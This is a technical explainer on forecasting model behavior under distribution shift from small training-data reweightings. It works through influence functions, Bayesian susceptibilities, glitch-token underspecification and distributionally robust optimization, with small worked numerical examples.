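# Predicting out-of-distribution behavior from small reweightings of the training data

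## Reweighting, distribution shift and the question that joins them

Out-of-distribution behavior is what a machine-learning model does when its inputs come from a different source than its training examples. Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that its average error is small on a collection of examples, such as patient records from one hospital or census records from one state. Statisticians treat the source of the examples as a probability distribution. The usual guarantees of good performance on new inputs hold only if those inputs come from the same distribution, and in practice those inputs often come from a different one.

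*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) analyzes a small example. A model trained on West Virginia census data predicts whether a person has a job. Its accuracy is 70% on the training data and 61% in Maryland.

The developer of such a model would want to know about the nine lost points before anyone in Maryland relies on the model, but labeled data from Maryland may be scarce. The developer does have the West Virginia data, and can work out how the trained model would change if some of those examples counted slightly more and others slightly less. This takes no new data, and if the change in weights is small enough, calculus can replace a second training run. It is an open question whether the result predicts what the model will do in Maryland.

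P is the training distribution, from which the training examples are drawn, and Q is the target distribution, from which examples come when the model is used. The loss measures the model's error on one example. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the training examples.

### Three kinds of shift

Each example pairs an input x with an outcome y. A distribution over these pairs specifies how often each input occurs and how the outcome depends on the input. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift.

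In a covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, Maryland may have more people from the demographic groups whose employment the model already predicted badly in West Virginia. In a conditional shift, often called "concept shift" in the literature, the relation between input and outcome changes. For example, two people with identical census entries, one in each state, may have different chances of holding a job, perhaps because of something the census does not record.

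The remaining kind is new support, where Q includes inputs that P never produces. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) give a hospital example in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*. Data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will perform in an intensive care unit, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department.

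Standard examples of covariate shift often include inputs outside the support of the training distribution P. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested only on cartoons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Both fit the definition because the correct label for a given input doesn't change. But if the training set has no cartoons, reweighting it can't add any. The reweighting question is therefore much easier for covariate shifts that stay within the support of P.

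New support also complicates the idea of a conditional shift. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that if P gives an input no probability, P does not determine how that input relates to its outcome. Asking whether the relation changed is therefore meaningless for such inputs, and no amount of training data would settle the question. Their own measure avoids this problem by pairing target inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and comparing outcomes across the pairs.

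Real shifts tend to combine more than one kind of change. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused alerts from a widely used sepsis-prediction model after nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* raises a change in the mix of cases as a possible cause. That change can be described in all three ways: more patients with abnormal vital signs, the same vital signs now pointing to a different illness, or patients unlike any in the training records.

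Cai and colleagues try to separate the parts of the drop. They construct a shared distribution of inputs, concentrated on those that are common under both P and Q, and go from P to Q in three steps. First they move the inputs from P to the shared distribution under the old relation, then they switch to the new relation, and finally they move the inputs to Q. The three changes in loss add up to the whole drop. If most of it comes from the first step, reweighting the West Virginia data may be enough. A large change in the second step calls for new labels or additional features, and a large change in the third calls for data on people whom the West Virginia survey rarely or never reached.

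### Two operations that share a name

Reweighting means changing how much each example counts, without adding or altering examples. Giving an example a weight of two has the same effect on an average as including a second copy. Researchers reweight both test data and training data, with different consequences.

Take the test data first, and hold the model fixed. Its loss on each example is then a constant, and the average loss is a weighted sum of constants. It is exactly linear in the weights, however far the weights move. This makes a useful calculation possible. If Q differs from P by a covariate shift inside the support of P, weight each example by the density ratio q(x)/p(x), which is how much more common the input is under Q than under P. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, go through the short proof that the weighted average under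 P equals the plain average under Q:

E_P[ (q(x)/p(x)) · loss ] = E_Q[ loss ]

If the assumptions hold, the model's expected loss in Maryland can therefore be estimated from West Virginia data alone. The estimate is unreliable when P and Q lie far apart, because a few examples with very large ratios dominate the average and the ratios become hard to estimate. Where p(x) is zero, the ratio is undefined. Subbaswamy and colleagues accept the same limit in their method, which searches for the subpopulation of a given size on which a fixed diagnostic model does worst. The method can change how often events occur in the data but cannot evaluate situations absent from it.

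Reweighting the training data and retraining changes the parameters, and with them the loss on every example. The weights act through a minimization, so these changes are generally nonlinear in the weights. The same density ratios also appear here, which is one reason the two operations are easy to confuse. Kimura and Hino's survey covers the ratios both in training, where they define the quantity to minimize, and in cross-validation, where they only correct the score of an already fitted model. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted training data at scale. They computed a weight for each pair of answers in a preference dataset and retrained a nine-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers, on the weighted data.

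Language-model developers face both operations in one problem. They mix text from several domains, such as code, books and encyclopedia articles, and want a low loss on some target blend of those domains. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, write the target loss as the sum of the domain losses, each multiplied by its importance in the blend. The target loss is therefore linear in the importances, but it is not linear in the training shares. In one of the fitted formulas they review, a domain's loss is a constant plus an exponential of a weighted sum of all the training shares, with a separate coefficient for every pair of domains. More code in the training mix changes the loss on books, which Dai and Zheng attribute partly to competition for the model's finite capacity.

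The mixture path connects a small change in the data to the full change from P to Q. It is the family of distributions (1−h)P + hQ, with h going from 0 to 1. At h = 0.02, 2% of examples come from Q. *Structural Inference* (2025) used this path, and Wang and colleagues later used it too. A fixed model's average loss changes linearly with h, but the loss of a model retrained at each h generally follows a curve. A first-order forecast extends the tangent to that curve at h = 0 out to the h of interest. Influence functions and susceptibilities, which measure a model's response to its data, both estimate such tangents.

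The path consists of reweightings of P only if everything that can occur under Q can also occur under P. This condition can hold even under a conditional shift. For example, if some people with a given census entry have jobs and others do not, weighting up the employed ones imitates a state where more such people have jobs. These weights must depend on the outcome as well as the input, so a density ratio of inputs alone is not enough. If Q contains inputs that never occur under P, the path stops being a reweighting as soon as h exceeds zero.

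### One example in full

Suppose the model is a straight line through the origin, y = wx, and least squares picks the slope w. The data come in two groups. Every example in group A has x = 1 and y = 0, and every example in group B has x = 3 and y = 3. Group B makes up a share p of the training data. The average squared error is

(1−p)w² + 9p(1−w)²

and it is smallest at

w = 9p/(1+8p).

Group A alone would give a slope of 0 and group B alone a slope of 1. No line through the origin fits both, so the share decides the compromise. (With an intercept the line y = 1.5x − 1.5 would pass through both points, and every p strictly between 0 and 1 would give that same line. The response to reweighting comes entirely from the model's inability to fit everything at once.)

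At p = 0.1, the slope is 0.5 and its derivative with respect to p, 9/(1+8p)², is 2.78. The linear forecast of the slope is therefore 0.5 + 2.78(p − 0.1).

| Share of group B, p | Slope after retraining | Linear forecast from p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.12 | 0.551 | 0.556 |
| 0.20 | 0.692 | 0.778 |
| 0.50 | 0.900 | 1.611 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 3.000 |

At p = 0.12 the forecast is off by less than one percent. At p = 1 it is three times too large and far outside the range from 0 to 1 that any mixture of the two groups could produce. On the mixture path, P is the data with a tenth of group B and Q is group B alone, so p = 0.12 corresponds to about h = 0.02 and p = 1 to h = 1.

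The derivative can be computed from the original fit alone, without the formula for w. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient at w = 0.5 is 0.5 for an example from A and −4.5 for one from B, so moving weight from A to B changes the average gradient at a rate of −5. The curvature of the average loss, which here is the average of x², is 1.8, so the derivative is 5/1.8, or 2.78. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) gives the general version for models with many parameters, in which a matrix of second derivatives replaces 1.8.

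That is also why it fails far from the old mix. The curvature is 1.8 at the old mix but 9 with group B alone. Group B's pull also weakens as the line approaches it. By p = 1, the true derivative has fallen to 0.11, one twenty-fifth of its starting value.

By contrast, if the model stays fixed at a slope of 0.5, its average squared error is 0.25 + 2s, where s is group B's share of the test data. Because this is linear in s, the value of 0.45 and the rate of change at s = 0.1 are enough to predict the error of 2.25 at s = 1 exactly. Linear extrapolation is less reliable for the squared error on group B when the model is retrained. That error is 2.25 at p = 0.1 and falls there at a rate of 25 per unit of p. Extrapolating to p = 0.12 gives 1.75, against a true value of 1.81. Extrapolating to p = 1 gives −20.25, which is impossible for a squared error, and the true value is zero.

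### An input that is always zero in training

Suppose the same model has a second input z with coefficient v, so that y = wx + vz, and z is zero in every training example. Then v has no effect on the model's training predictions, so every value of v fits equally well. The final value of v depends on the training procedure. Gradient descent alone, which adjusts parameters step by step to reduce the loss, leaves v at its starting value. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, moves v toward zero.

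Reweighting cannot change v in any other way. The forecast "v does not respond to the weights" is correct at both p = 0.12 and p = 1, but it does not help predict the output when z = 1. At x = 3 and z = 1, the model with slope 0.5 predicts 1.5 + v, so a model with v = 0 predicts 1.5 and a model with v = 4 predicts 5.5. The two models agree on every training example, however the examples are weighted. This is a small instance of underspecification, in which many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) describes the same situation in deep networks, where parameter settings with equally low loss can solve a task in qualitatively different ways.

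Let Q consist of examples with x = 0, z = 1 and y = 2. Along the mixture path, least squares sets v to exactly 2 for any h above zero, however small, but at h = 0 v can take any value. So v has no derivative at h = 0 to extrapolate from, and the case fails the conditions that Giordano and colleagues set for their approximation. Adding a small penalty λv² to the average squared error gives a smooth but very steep curve, v = 2h/(h+λ). With λ = 0.001, the linear forecast of v at h = 0.01 is 20, while the true value is 1.82. Even this poor forecast requires knowing what an example from Q looks like, and the training data alone don't provide that information.

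Language models contain real counterparts of z. They read text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own vector of parameters, called its input embedding, which is used only when the token appears. Developers usually build the vocabulary separately from the model, sometimes from different data, so some tokens hardly occur in training. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that, in models with separate input and output embeddings, the input embedding of such a token behaves as v does, staying at its initial value or, with weight decay, shrinking toward zero.

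Land and Bartolo used embeddings to find candidates for such tokens, then prompted each model to repeat them. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it even a 1% probability. In GPT-J 6B, which uses the vocabulary of the older model GPT-2, they confirmed 200 of 999 candidates, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", the best known of these "glitch tokens". In GPT-NeoX 20B, whose vocabulary was built from the same dataset the model was trained on, they confirmed 10 of 993.

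Glitch tokens persist in current models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the whole vocabularies of ten models and found that on average 14.88% of tokens failed at least one of three tasks: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. This figure doesn't measure how many tokens were unseen in training, since a model can miscount the characters of a token it saw constantly. The failures can still affect users. In one example, a model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but a game about building forts when the space was removed. Replacing the faulty tokens with equivalent sequences of ordinary ones repaired about 85% of the failures without changing the models' parameters.

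### Four views and four questions

Researchers who work with reweightings disagree about how much they reveal. Some think a model's response to small reweightings shows how it generalizes, because the response reflects the internal structure that produces its behavior everywhere. Others don't forecast the particular shift but prepare for the worst one nearby, as distributionally robust optimization (DRO) does by minimizing the worst average loss over a set of distributions near P. A third group treats real shifts as random reweightings, so that the spread of a result across many small perturbations indicates how far it may move in a new setting. A fourth group thinks reweightings cannot reveal the behavior that matters, because that behavior depends on inputs like z. The groups disagree on four factual questions: how far along the mixture path a first-order forecast stays accurate; how much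 of a real distribution shift is a reweighting; whether reweighted training changes what deep networks do under shift, given that many of them can fit every training example whatever its weight; and how well the forecasts match the results of retraining the model.

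## First view: a model's response to small reweightings shows how it generalizes

The argument for this view starts from underspecification, which means that networks can fit the training data equally well yet behave differently on unfamiliar data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues attribute these differences to internal structure, the algorithms and representations that training builds into the parameters. Test scores on familiar data can't distinguish such networks, but a measurement that depends on their structure might. Patterns in the data shape that structure during training, so the data is the natural thing to perturb.

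*Structural Inference* borrows its definition of structure from condensed-matter physics, where a material's structure is whatever causes the patterns in its responses to disturbances. Physicists can't track every atom in a magnet, so they apply a weak field and measure how the magnetization changes. For a neural network, a small reweighting of the training data replaces the field. If the network's response reveals its structure, and the same structure produces its outputs on every input, then measurements made with training data tell us something about how the network behaves on data it wasn't trained on.

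Most of the published work supports inferring a model's structure from its response to small reweightings of the training data. Much less of it supports using that structure to predict how the model will behave under a real distribution shift. The measurement comes from a derivative that statisticians used long before deep learning.

### The influence function

Let L(w) be the average training loss at parameters w. Training ends at parameters w* where the loss is at a minimum, so its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, is zero:

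∇L(w*) = 0

Now give one example, with loss ℓ(w), a small extra weight ε. Training minimizes L + εℓ instead, and the minimum moves to w* + Δ, where

∇L(w* + Δ) + ε∇ℓ(w* + Δ) = 0

Since Δ is small, a linear approximation can replace the first term. The gradient of L is zero at w*, so all that remains of it is HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at w*. In the second term, moving from w* to w* + Δ makes a difference of only ε times something small, which the approximation drops. That leaves HΔ + ε∇ℓ(w*) = 0, or

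Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w*)

The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that raises the example's loss fastest. The minus sign reverses this, because giving the example more weight moves the parameters toward values that fit it better. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the data, so the same change in weight moves the parameters much further where the training loss is nearly flat than where it curves sharply. With more than one parameter, H⁻¹ also changes the direction of the step, because moving one parameter alters the best values of the others.

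For any observable φ, the chain rule then gives

change in φ ≈ −ε ∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w*)

The factor multiplying ε is the influence of the example on φ. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) sets out the conditions: the training loss has continuous second derivatives, w* is a local minimum, and H has an inverse. The implicit function theorem then guarantees a single minimum near w* for all example weights close enough to the original ones, but it doesn't specify how close they must be.

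The sample mean is the simplest example. If the loss of an observation x is ½(w − x)², the Hessian is 1 and the gradient is w − x, so extra weight ε moves the mean by ε(x − w). This shift grows without limit as x gets farther from the mean, whereas the effect of a single observation on the median is bounded. Robust statistics studies this kind of sensitivity, and Hampel (1974) gave the field its standard tool in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*. Cook (1977) looked for the observations that most affect a fitted regression line.

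The infinitesimal jackknife also uses this derivative. The ordinary jackknife measures how variable an estimate is by leaving out one observation at a time and refitting. The infinitesimal version lowers an observation's weight by a tiny amount and uses the derivative instead of refitting.

Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, tracing a model's predictions back to training examples. The main obstacle was the size of the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Researchers therefore approximate the product of H⁻¹ with a gradient without writing out the matrix. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this for large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.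 Their approximation, EK-FAC, ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. As Kreer and colleagues point out, these simplifications introduce errors that more data can't remove.

### A training derivative and a model that is never retrained

All of this describes how reweighting the training data would change the parameters, but a deployed model's parameters stay at w*. Its average loss under the target distribution Q is L_Q(w*), which doesn't depend on how training would respond to reweighting.

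However, the loss has two parts. One part would remain even if the developer trained the same kind of model on Q. The rest is an excess that arises because the model was fitted to P, and retraining on Q would remove it. A derivative of training can therefore help to estimate the excess.

Write g for the gradient of Q's loss at w*, and H_Q for its Hessian there. Near w*,

L_Q(w* + Δ) ≈ L_Q(w*) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀH_QΔ

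The right-hand side is lowest at Δ = −H_Q⁻¹g, and substituting this value gives

gain from retraining ≈ ½ gᵀ H_Q⁻¹ g

The factor of one half appears because the slope falls to zero on the way to the new minimum. If the slope stayed at its initial value, the gain would be twice as large.

If Q is close to P, the two distributions have nearly the same Hessian, so H_P, which requires only the training data, can replace H_Q. The formula is then related to the influence function, which *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) defines for any observable and any shift in the data. With Q's loss as the observable and a move toward Q as the shift, the influence function is −gᵀH_P⁻¹g, and the gain is half its magnitude.

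We can check this in the two-group example, using squared error as the loss. Under P, a tenth of the examples belong to group B, the trained slope is 0.5, and the curvature of the loss is 3.6. If group B's share in Q is 0.12, Q's loss has a gradient of −0.2 at a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of 3.92, so the gain is ½ × 0.04/3.92, or about 0.0051. If Q contains only group B, the gradient is −9 and the curvature is 18, so the gain is ½ × 81/18, or 2.25.

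| Share of group B in Q | Loss of the fixed model | True gain from retraining | Gain computed with P's Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.490 | 0.0051 | 0.0056 |
| 0.20 | 0.650 | 0.096 | 0.139 |
| 0.50 | 1.250 | 0.800 | 2.222 |
| 1.00 | 2.250 | 2.250 | 11.250 |

Q's Hessian gives the true gain in every row because the squared error of a straight line is exactly quadratic in the slope. This isn't guaranteed for a deep network. The gain predicted from P's Hessian is 9% too high in the first row and five times too high in the last, where the prediction is 11.25 even though the total loss is only 2.25.

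The first row also shows that the formula accounts for only a small part of the change in loss when the shift is small. The fixed model's loss rises from 0.45 under P to 0.49 under Q, and retraining would recover only 0.005 of that. The rest of the rise comes from Q having more of the examples that this line fits badly, which reweighting the test data would already have revealed. As Q moves away from P along the mixture path, the change in the fixed model's loss grows in proportion to the distance, while the gain from retraining at first grows with the square of the distance.

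To use the formula, a developer needs g, which requires either labeled examples from Q or a guess about which training examples Q will weight more heavily. In the second case, g is a weighted average of gradients that the developer can already compute. The developer could then compare many hypothetical shifts before any of them occurs, and see which would leave the trained model furthest from one suited to the new data.

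### Susceptibilities

The derivation requires H⁻¹, but a deep network's Hessian has no inverse because many changes to the parameters leave the training loss unchanged. The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant γ to each diagonal entry of H and has the same effect as penalizing distance from w*. Susceptibilities instead replace the single point w* with a distribution over parameter settings near it.

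The cloud is the local posterior, with density

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L(w) − (γ/2) |w − w*|² )

Here n is the number of examples and β is an "inverse temperature", a term from physics. Their product sets how quickly the probability falls as the training loss rises. The constant γ keeps the cloud near w*. Settings that fit the training data about as well as w* are common in the cloud, and settings with a much higher loss are extremely rare.

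Write ⟨φ⟩ for the average of an observable φ over the cloud. Moving a distance h along the mixture path replaces L with (1−h)L_P + hL_Q, which changes the cloud and so the average. The susceptibility is the rate of this change at the start of the path, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0

No one has to retrain anything to find this derivative. The average is a ratio of two integrals over w, with the density in both. Let ΔL = L_Q − L_P. Differentiating the density with respect to h brings down a factor of −nβΔL, so the numerator contributes −nβ⟨φΔL⟩. The denominator, which keeps the total probability at one, contributes +nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. Dividing by nβ leaves

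χ = −( ⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ ) = −Cov[φ, ΔL]

Physicists call this identity the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. It equates a system's response to a disturbance with a covariance in the undisturbed system. If settings in the cloud with a high φ also tend to do well on Q compared with P, training on slightly more of Q will raise φ. The covariance describes the loss surface around the parameters that the developer deploys, which is another reason a training derivative can matter for a model with fixed parameters.

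In the two-group example, with φ = w and no localizing constant, the cloud is a bell curve around 0.5 with variance 1/(3.6nβ). At w = 0.5, ΔL falls at a rate of 9 as w rises, and by symmetry its curvature adds nothing to the covariance. The covariance is therefore −9/(3.6nβ), so the slope changes at a rate of 2.5 per unit of h, which exactly matches the true derivative along the mixture path. The match fails when the localizing constant γ is added. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the values *Structural Inference* used for a language model, the same calculation gives 0.66. The sign is still right, but the size depends heavily on a setting the researcher picks. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to choose these settings, which are part of the definition of the quantity they measure.

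**One number per example.** The susceptibility toward any Q breaks up into contributions from single examples. For an example z with loss ℓ_z, the contribution is

χ_z = −Cov[φ, ℓ_z − L]

Averaging χ_z over Q gives the susceptibility toward Q, and averaging it over P gives zero. So one pass over the examples yields the first-order response to every reweighting of them. *Structural Inference* tested this with estimated values by comparing averages of χ_z with susceptibilities measured directly on mixtures containing 10% of the new data. The correlation was 0.958, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 9.79, where the theory predicts 10.

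**Sampling the cloud.** No one can compute the averages exactly for a real network, so researchers draw samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step updates the parameters by

w ← w − (ε/2) [ nβ ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w − w*) ] + noise

where ε is now the step size and the noise is random with variance ε. The first term in the brackets moves the parameters downhill on a random batch of training examples, and the second pulls them back toward w*. The noise keeps them from settling, so that over many steps they visit different settings roughly as often as the local posterior prescribes. At each visit the researcher records φ and the loss on every example of interest, then computes the covariances from the records.

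*Structural Inference* ran four such chains, with 200 draws per chain, or 100 for the per-example values. Its main stated limitation is the quality of this sampling, partly because successive draws resemble each other. Kreer and colleagues warn that the usual proofs that SGLD converges may not apply to deep networks. Elliott and Murfet cite a proof that covariances under the posterior for a finite training set approach the values for the underlying distribution as the data grow. That proof assumes the draws are accurate, so it doesn't address these sampling problems.

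### The Bayesian influence function

If the observable is the loss on another example, Kreer and colleagues call the covariance the Bayesian influence function. They show that its leading term is the classical influence function when the Hessian H is invertible and there is plenty of data. Under those conditions, the posterior is approximately Gaussian, with mean w* and covariance matrix H⁻¹. The linear parts of φ and ℓ then have covariance ∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ, which gives the classical formula, including its minus sign. The next term depends on the curvatures of φ and ℓ and shrinks faster as the dataset grows. Adding the localizing constant replaces H with H + γI, the damped version that practitioners were already using.

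When H has no inverse, the classical influence function doesn't exist, but the covariance still does. This is Elliott and Murfet's main reason for reformulating the theory in terms of covariances.

However, a quantity that exists can still be a poor forecast. In the earlier example, where the input z is always zero in training, only γ limits how widely the cloud spreads along the coefficient v. Starting from v = 0, again with nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the covariance formula predicts that v will rise by 0.4 per unit of h, whereas least squares jumps straight to 2. The formula gets the direction right because it uses the examples from Q, but the value 0.4 comes entirely from the sampler's settings.

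The method picks up relationships in meaning in real models. Kreer and colleagues computed influences between single tokens in the language model Pythia-2.8B. The strongest links included those between words and their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and between numerals and their spellings, such as "3" and "three". When the sampler changed the parameters in a way that raised the loss on one token, the loss on its counterpart tended to rise too. These examples were chosen to give an intuition, but they are the kind of link we would hope to find if responses reflect shared mechanisms.

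### Reading structure from a response matrix

To study a model's structure, researchers choose observables that belong to particular parts of the model. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, one such part is an attention head, which carries information from earlier tokens to the current position. The observable for a head is the rise in training loss when that head's parameters vary and all the others stay at their trained values. Researchers compute each head's susceptibility for many tokens and collect the results in a response matrix, with one row per token and one column per head.

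Elliott and Murfet demonstrate the idea on a simulated magnet whose structure is known in advance. The magnet is a 20-by-20 grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbors. Walls divide the grid into three regions, two of which can affect each other only through the third. They drew 20,000 configurations and computed the covariance of each of six probe spins with the total magnetization of each region. Every probe covaried most strongly with its own region, and the covariances across the wall were close to zero. Each of the two probes in the open region covaried more with the nearer of the other two regions. Someone could have recovered the layout from these covariances alone.

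*Structural Inference* applied the method to a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. Earlier researchers had worked out what several of the heads do, so the study could compare its results with theirs. It sampled 20,000 tokens from each source in the Pile, a large public text collection that includes code, court opinions, scientific papers and emails. It then built a response matrix for each layer and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table.

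The first component covers 95% of the variation in one layer and 99% in the other. It is nearly the same for all heads and separates tokens that begin words from tokens that end them. The second covers only 1.83% and 0.39%, but it separates the five heads of the "induction circuit" from all the rest. This circuit continues repeated sequences. For example, if "Prior Art" has appeared in the text and "Prior" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "Art". In the data, the second component separates repeated sequences from word endings. The heads split the same way in all four training runs that the study examined. A third component partly matches heads known to help with closing brackets, though this match is less clear, according to the study.

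The induction result is good evidence that responses carry information about structure, because the analysis did not use the earlier findings about the heads. But it is a rediscovery in a tiny model, and it rests on a component that explains less than 2% of the variation. In another check, the responses have almost no correlation with how the loss changes when researchers switch a head off, a common test of what a head contributes. *Structural Inference* counts this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. It also means that the two measures give different results about a head's role, and this check doesn't establish which better predicts behavior on new data.

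The per-token values can help explain why a head responds to a shift. When the mix moved toward computer code, one first-layer head had an unusually negative response. The space character accounted for a little under a third of the gap between this head's negative contributions and another head's. Spaces are frequent in code, and this head responds strongly to them. A head's response to a token can also depend on context. In scientific papers, one head responded positively to "to" as an English word and negatively to the same token inside commands of the typesetting language LaTeX.

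### Clusters of responses

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, extended this work using Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. For each of 780,000 tokens in context, they computed a response vector with one number per attention head, then looked for groups of tokens with similar vectors.

Their theory gives a reason to expect such groups. Picture a huge table with a row for every context, a column for every possible next token and the true probabilities as entries. A singular value decomposition breaks this table into "modes", each of which pairs a pattern in the contexts with a pattern in what follows. In a simplified language where a full stop precedes either a capitalized word or a new line, one mode captures the average mix of the two continuations. Another captures the contrast between contexts that favor capitals and contexts that favor new lines.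 Gordon and colleagues show that the response to a token y in context x is a weighted sum over pairs of modes:

χ(x, y) = Σ s(x, y) · χ_mode − constant

The weights s depend only on the data, and the mode responses χ_mode are the same for every token. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their weights are similar and so are their response vectors. If they differ only in a mode the model doesn't respond to, their response vectors are identical even though their weights differ.

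If two kinds of text have the same response vector, moving weight from one to the other has no first-order effect on any of the heads' observables. Changing only the balance between them would therefore leave this part of the model's structure as it was, at least while the change is small.

Gordon and colleagues linked each token to those with the most similar vectors, then searched for clusters with many links inside and few leading out. They found 510 clusters, which group tokens by function more than by spelling. For example, asterisks used for multiplication fall in different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. A language model labeled the clusters and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members.

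Gordon and colleagues checked their clusters against features from a separate method, sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break a model's internal activity into a few recurring features at a time. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a matching feature. The features came from Pythia-70M, a larger model in the same family, because none were available for Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the match rate, since each token belongs to at most one cluster but usually activates several features.

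It is less clear how well the approach scales. The clusters from the small model were more tightly grouped than random sets of tokens in every larger Pythia model tested, up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when the researchers searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models have presumably learned more patterns, so the method is probably missing some. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling may be harder and distances between vectors noisier in larger models, and note that nobody has yet demonstrated the analysis on a frontier model. Cost is not the main barrier at this size, since *Structural Inference* puts the price of analyzing every attention head of the 1.4-billion-parameter model at about $5,000 for one saved version.

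### How much prediction the holders claim

The program aims to do much more than read structure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want training to become a form of engineering, with control over a model's behavior even in environments that differ from the training environment. The talk summary in Hoogland (2025), *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes the underlying theory as an attempt to "understand and predict" how AI systems generalize. But *SLT for AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) lists how learned algorithms generalize under distribution shift as an open question.

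The experimental papers claim less. *Structural Inference* presents its method as a tool for interpretability, and Gordon and colleagues describe theirs as a way to infer internal structure. Their main results concern heads, patterns and clusters, and do not include forecasts of accuracy or loss on shifted data.

The choice of observable makes such a forecast hard to extract. A head's observable is the rise in training loss above its minimum, so its gradient at w* is zero, and its classical influence function is too. Elliott and Murfet find that in the regular case, where the Hessian has an inverse, the leading term that remains depends on the second and third derivatives of the loss. A head's susceptibility thus measures how the shape of the loss surface around it would change if the data changed. *Structural Inference* relates this to a change in the complexity of what the head has learned.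 Predicting how many errors a model will make on Q would take a further theory, which none of these papers supplies.

*Structural Inference* also limits the size of the shifts it considers. If Q is very different from P, the trained parameters may be far from a minimum of Q's loss. The study therefore mixes in only 10% of the new data and treats the result as a response to a small disturbance. Judging which of two new settings is more dangerous requires comparing sizes between different shifts, but the paper advises against reading much into such comparisons, because the scale of h is arbitrary and some target distributions lie further away than others.

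The claim is easier to test when the observable is a behavior, such as the loss on examples from Q. The susceptibility then predicts how that loss would change if the developer retrained on a slightly different mix, and the developer can check the prediction by doing so. Patterning inverts the response matrix to choose training weights that should produce a desired change, so training with those weights also tests the theory.

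## Second view: prepare for the worst nearby reweighting

Estimating how far a model will be from the best one for a target distribution Q requires some knowledge of Q, which developers often lack. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model may not know how next winter's patients will differ from those in the training records. People who hold the second view therefore don't try to forecast Q, and instead look for a model whose loss stays tolerable under every distribution near the training distribution P. If Q is one of these distributions, the model's worst loss over the set is an upper bound on its loss on Q.

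Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) makes this a training objective. Let U be a set of distributions around P. DRO looks for the parameters w that minimize

max over Q in U of E_Q[ ℓ(w) ]

Ordinary training is the special case where U contains only P. Researchers often describe the general case as a game in which the developer picks a model, and an adversary who can see the model then picks the distribution in U with the highest loss. The adversary's step can also be used alone to stress-test a finished model without retraining it.

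### Which distributions count as near

Most choices of U limit the density ratio t = q/p, which is the weight the adversary gives an example. A chi-square ball of radius r contains every Q for which the average of (t − 1)² under P is at most r, so √r limits the typical change in weight. A KL ball limits the average of t log t under P, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q. U can also cap every weight at 1/α. The adversary then gives the maximum weight to the fraction α of examples with the highest loss and zero to the rest, so the worst-case loss is the average loss in the worst subpopulation of that size.

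All of these sets contain only reweightings of P, so the bound doesn't cover new support.

A Wasserstein ball allows new inputs. It limits how much probability can move and how far, usually by bounding the total of the amount moved times the distance. The adversary can move a training example to an input outside the training data, as long as it is close enough to stay within the limit. Using this ball requires choosing a distance and making an assumption about whether and how the outcome changes when the input moves.

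That assumption matters a lot in the earlier model y = wx + vz, where z is zero in every training example. No reweighting of those examples constrains v. Suppose the adversary can also change z slightly while the outcome stays the same. Any nonzero v then lets the adversary raise the loss, so DRO sets v to zero. The model now makes a definite prediction for new values of z, but only because we assumed that z doesn't affect the outcome. That assumption is wrong in the earlier target distribution, where y = 2 whenever z = 1 and the right value of v was 2.

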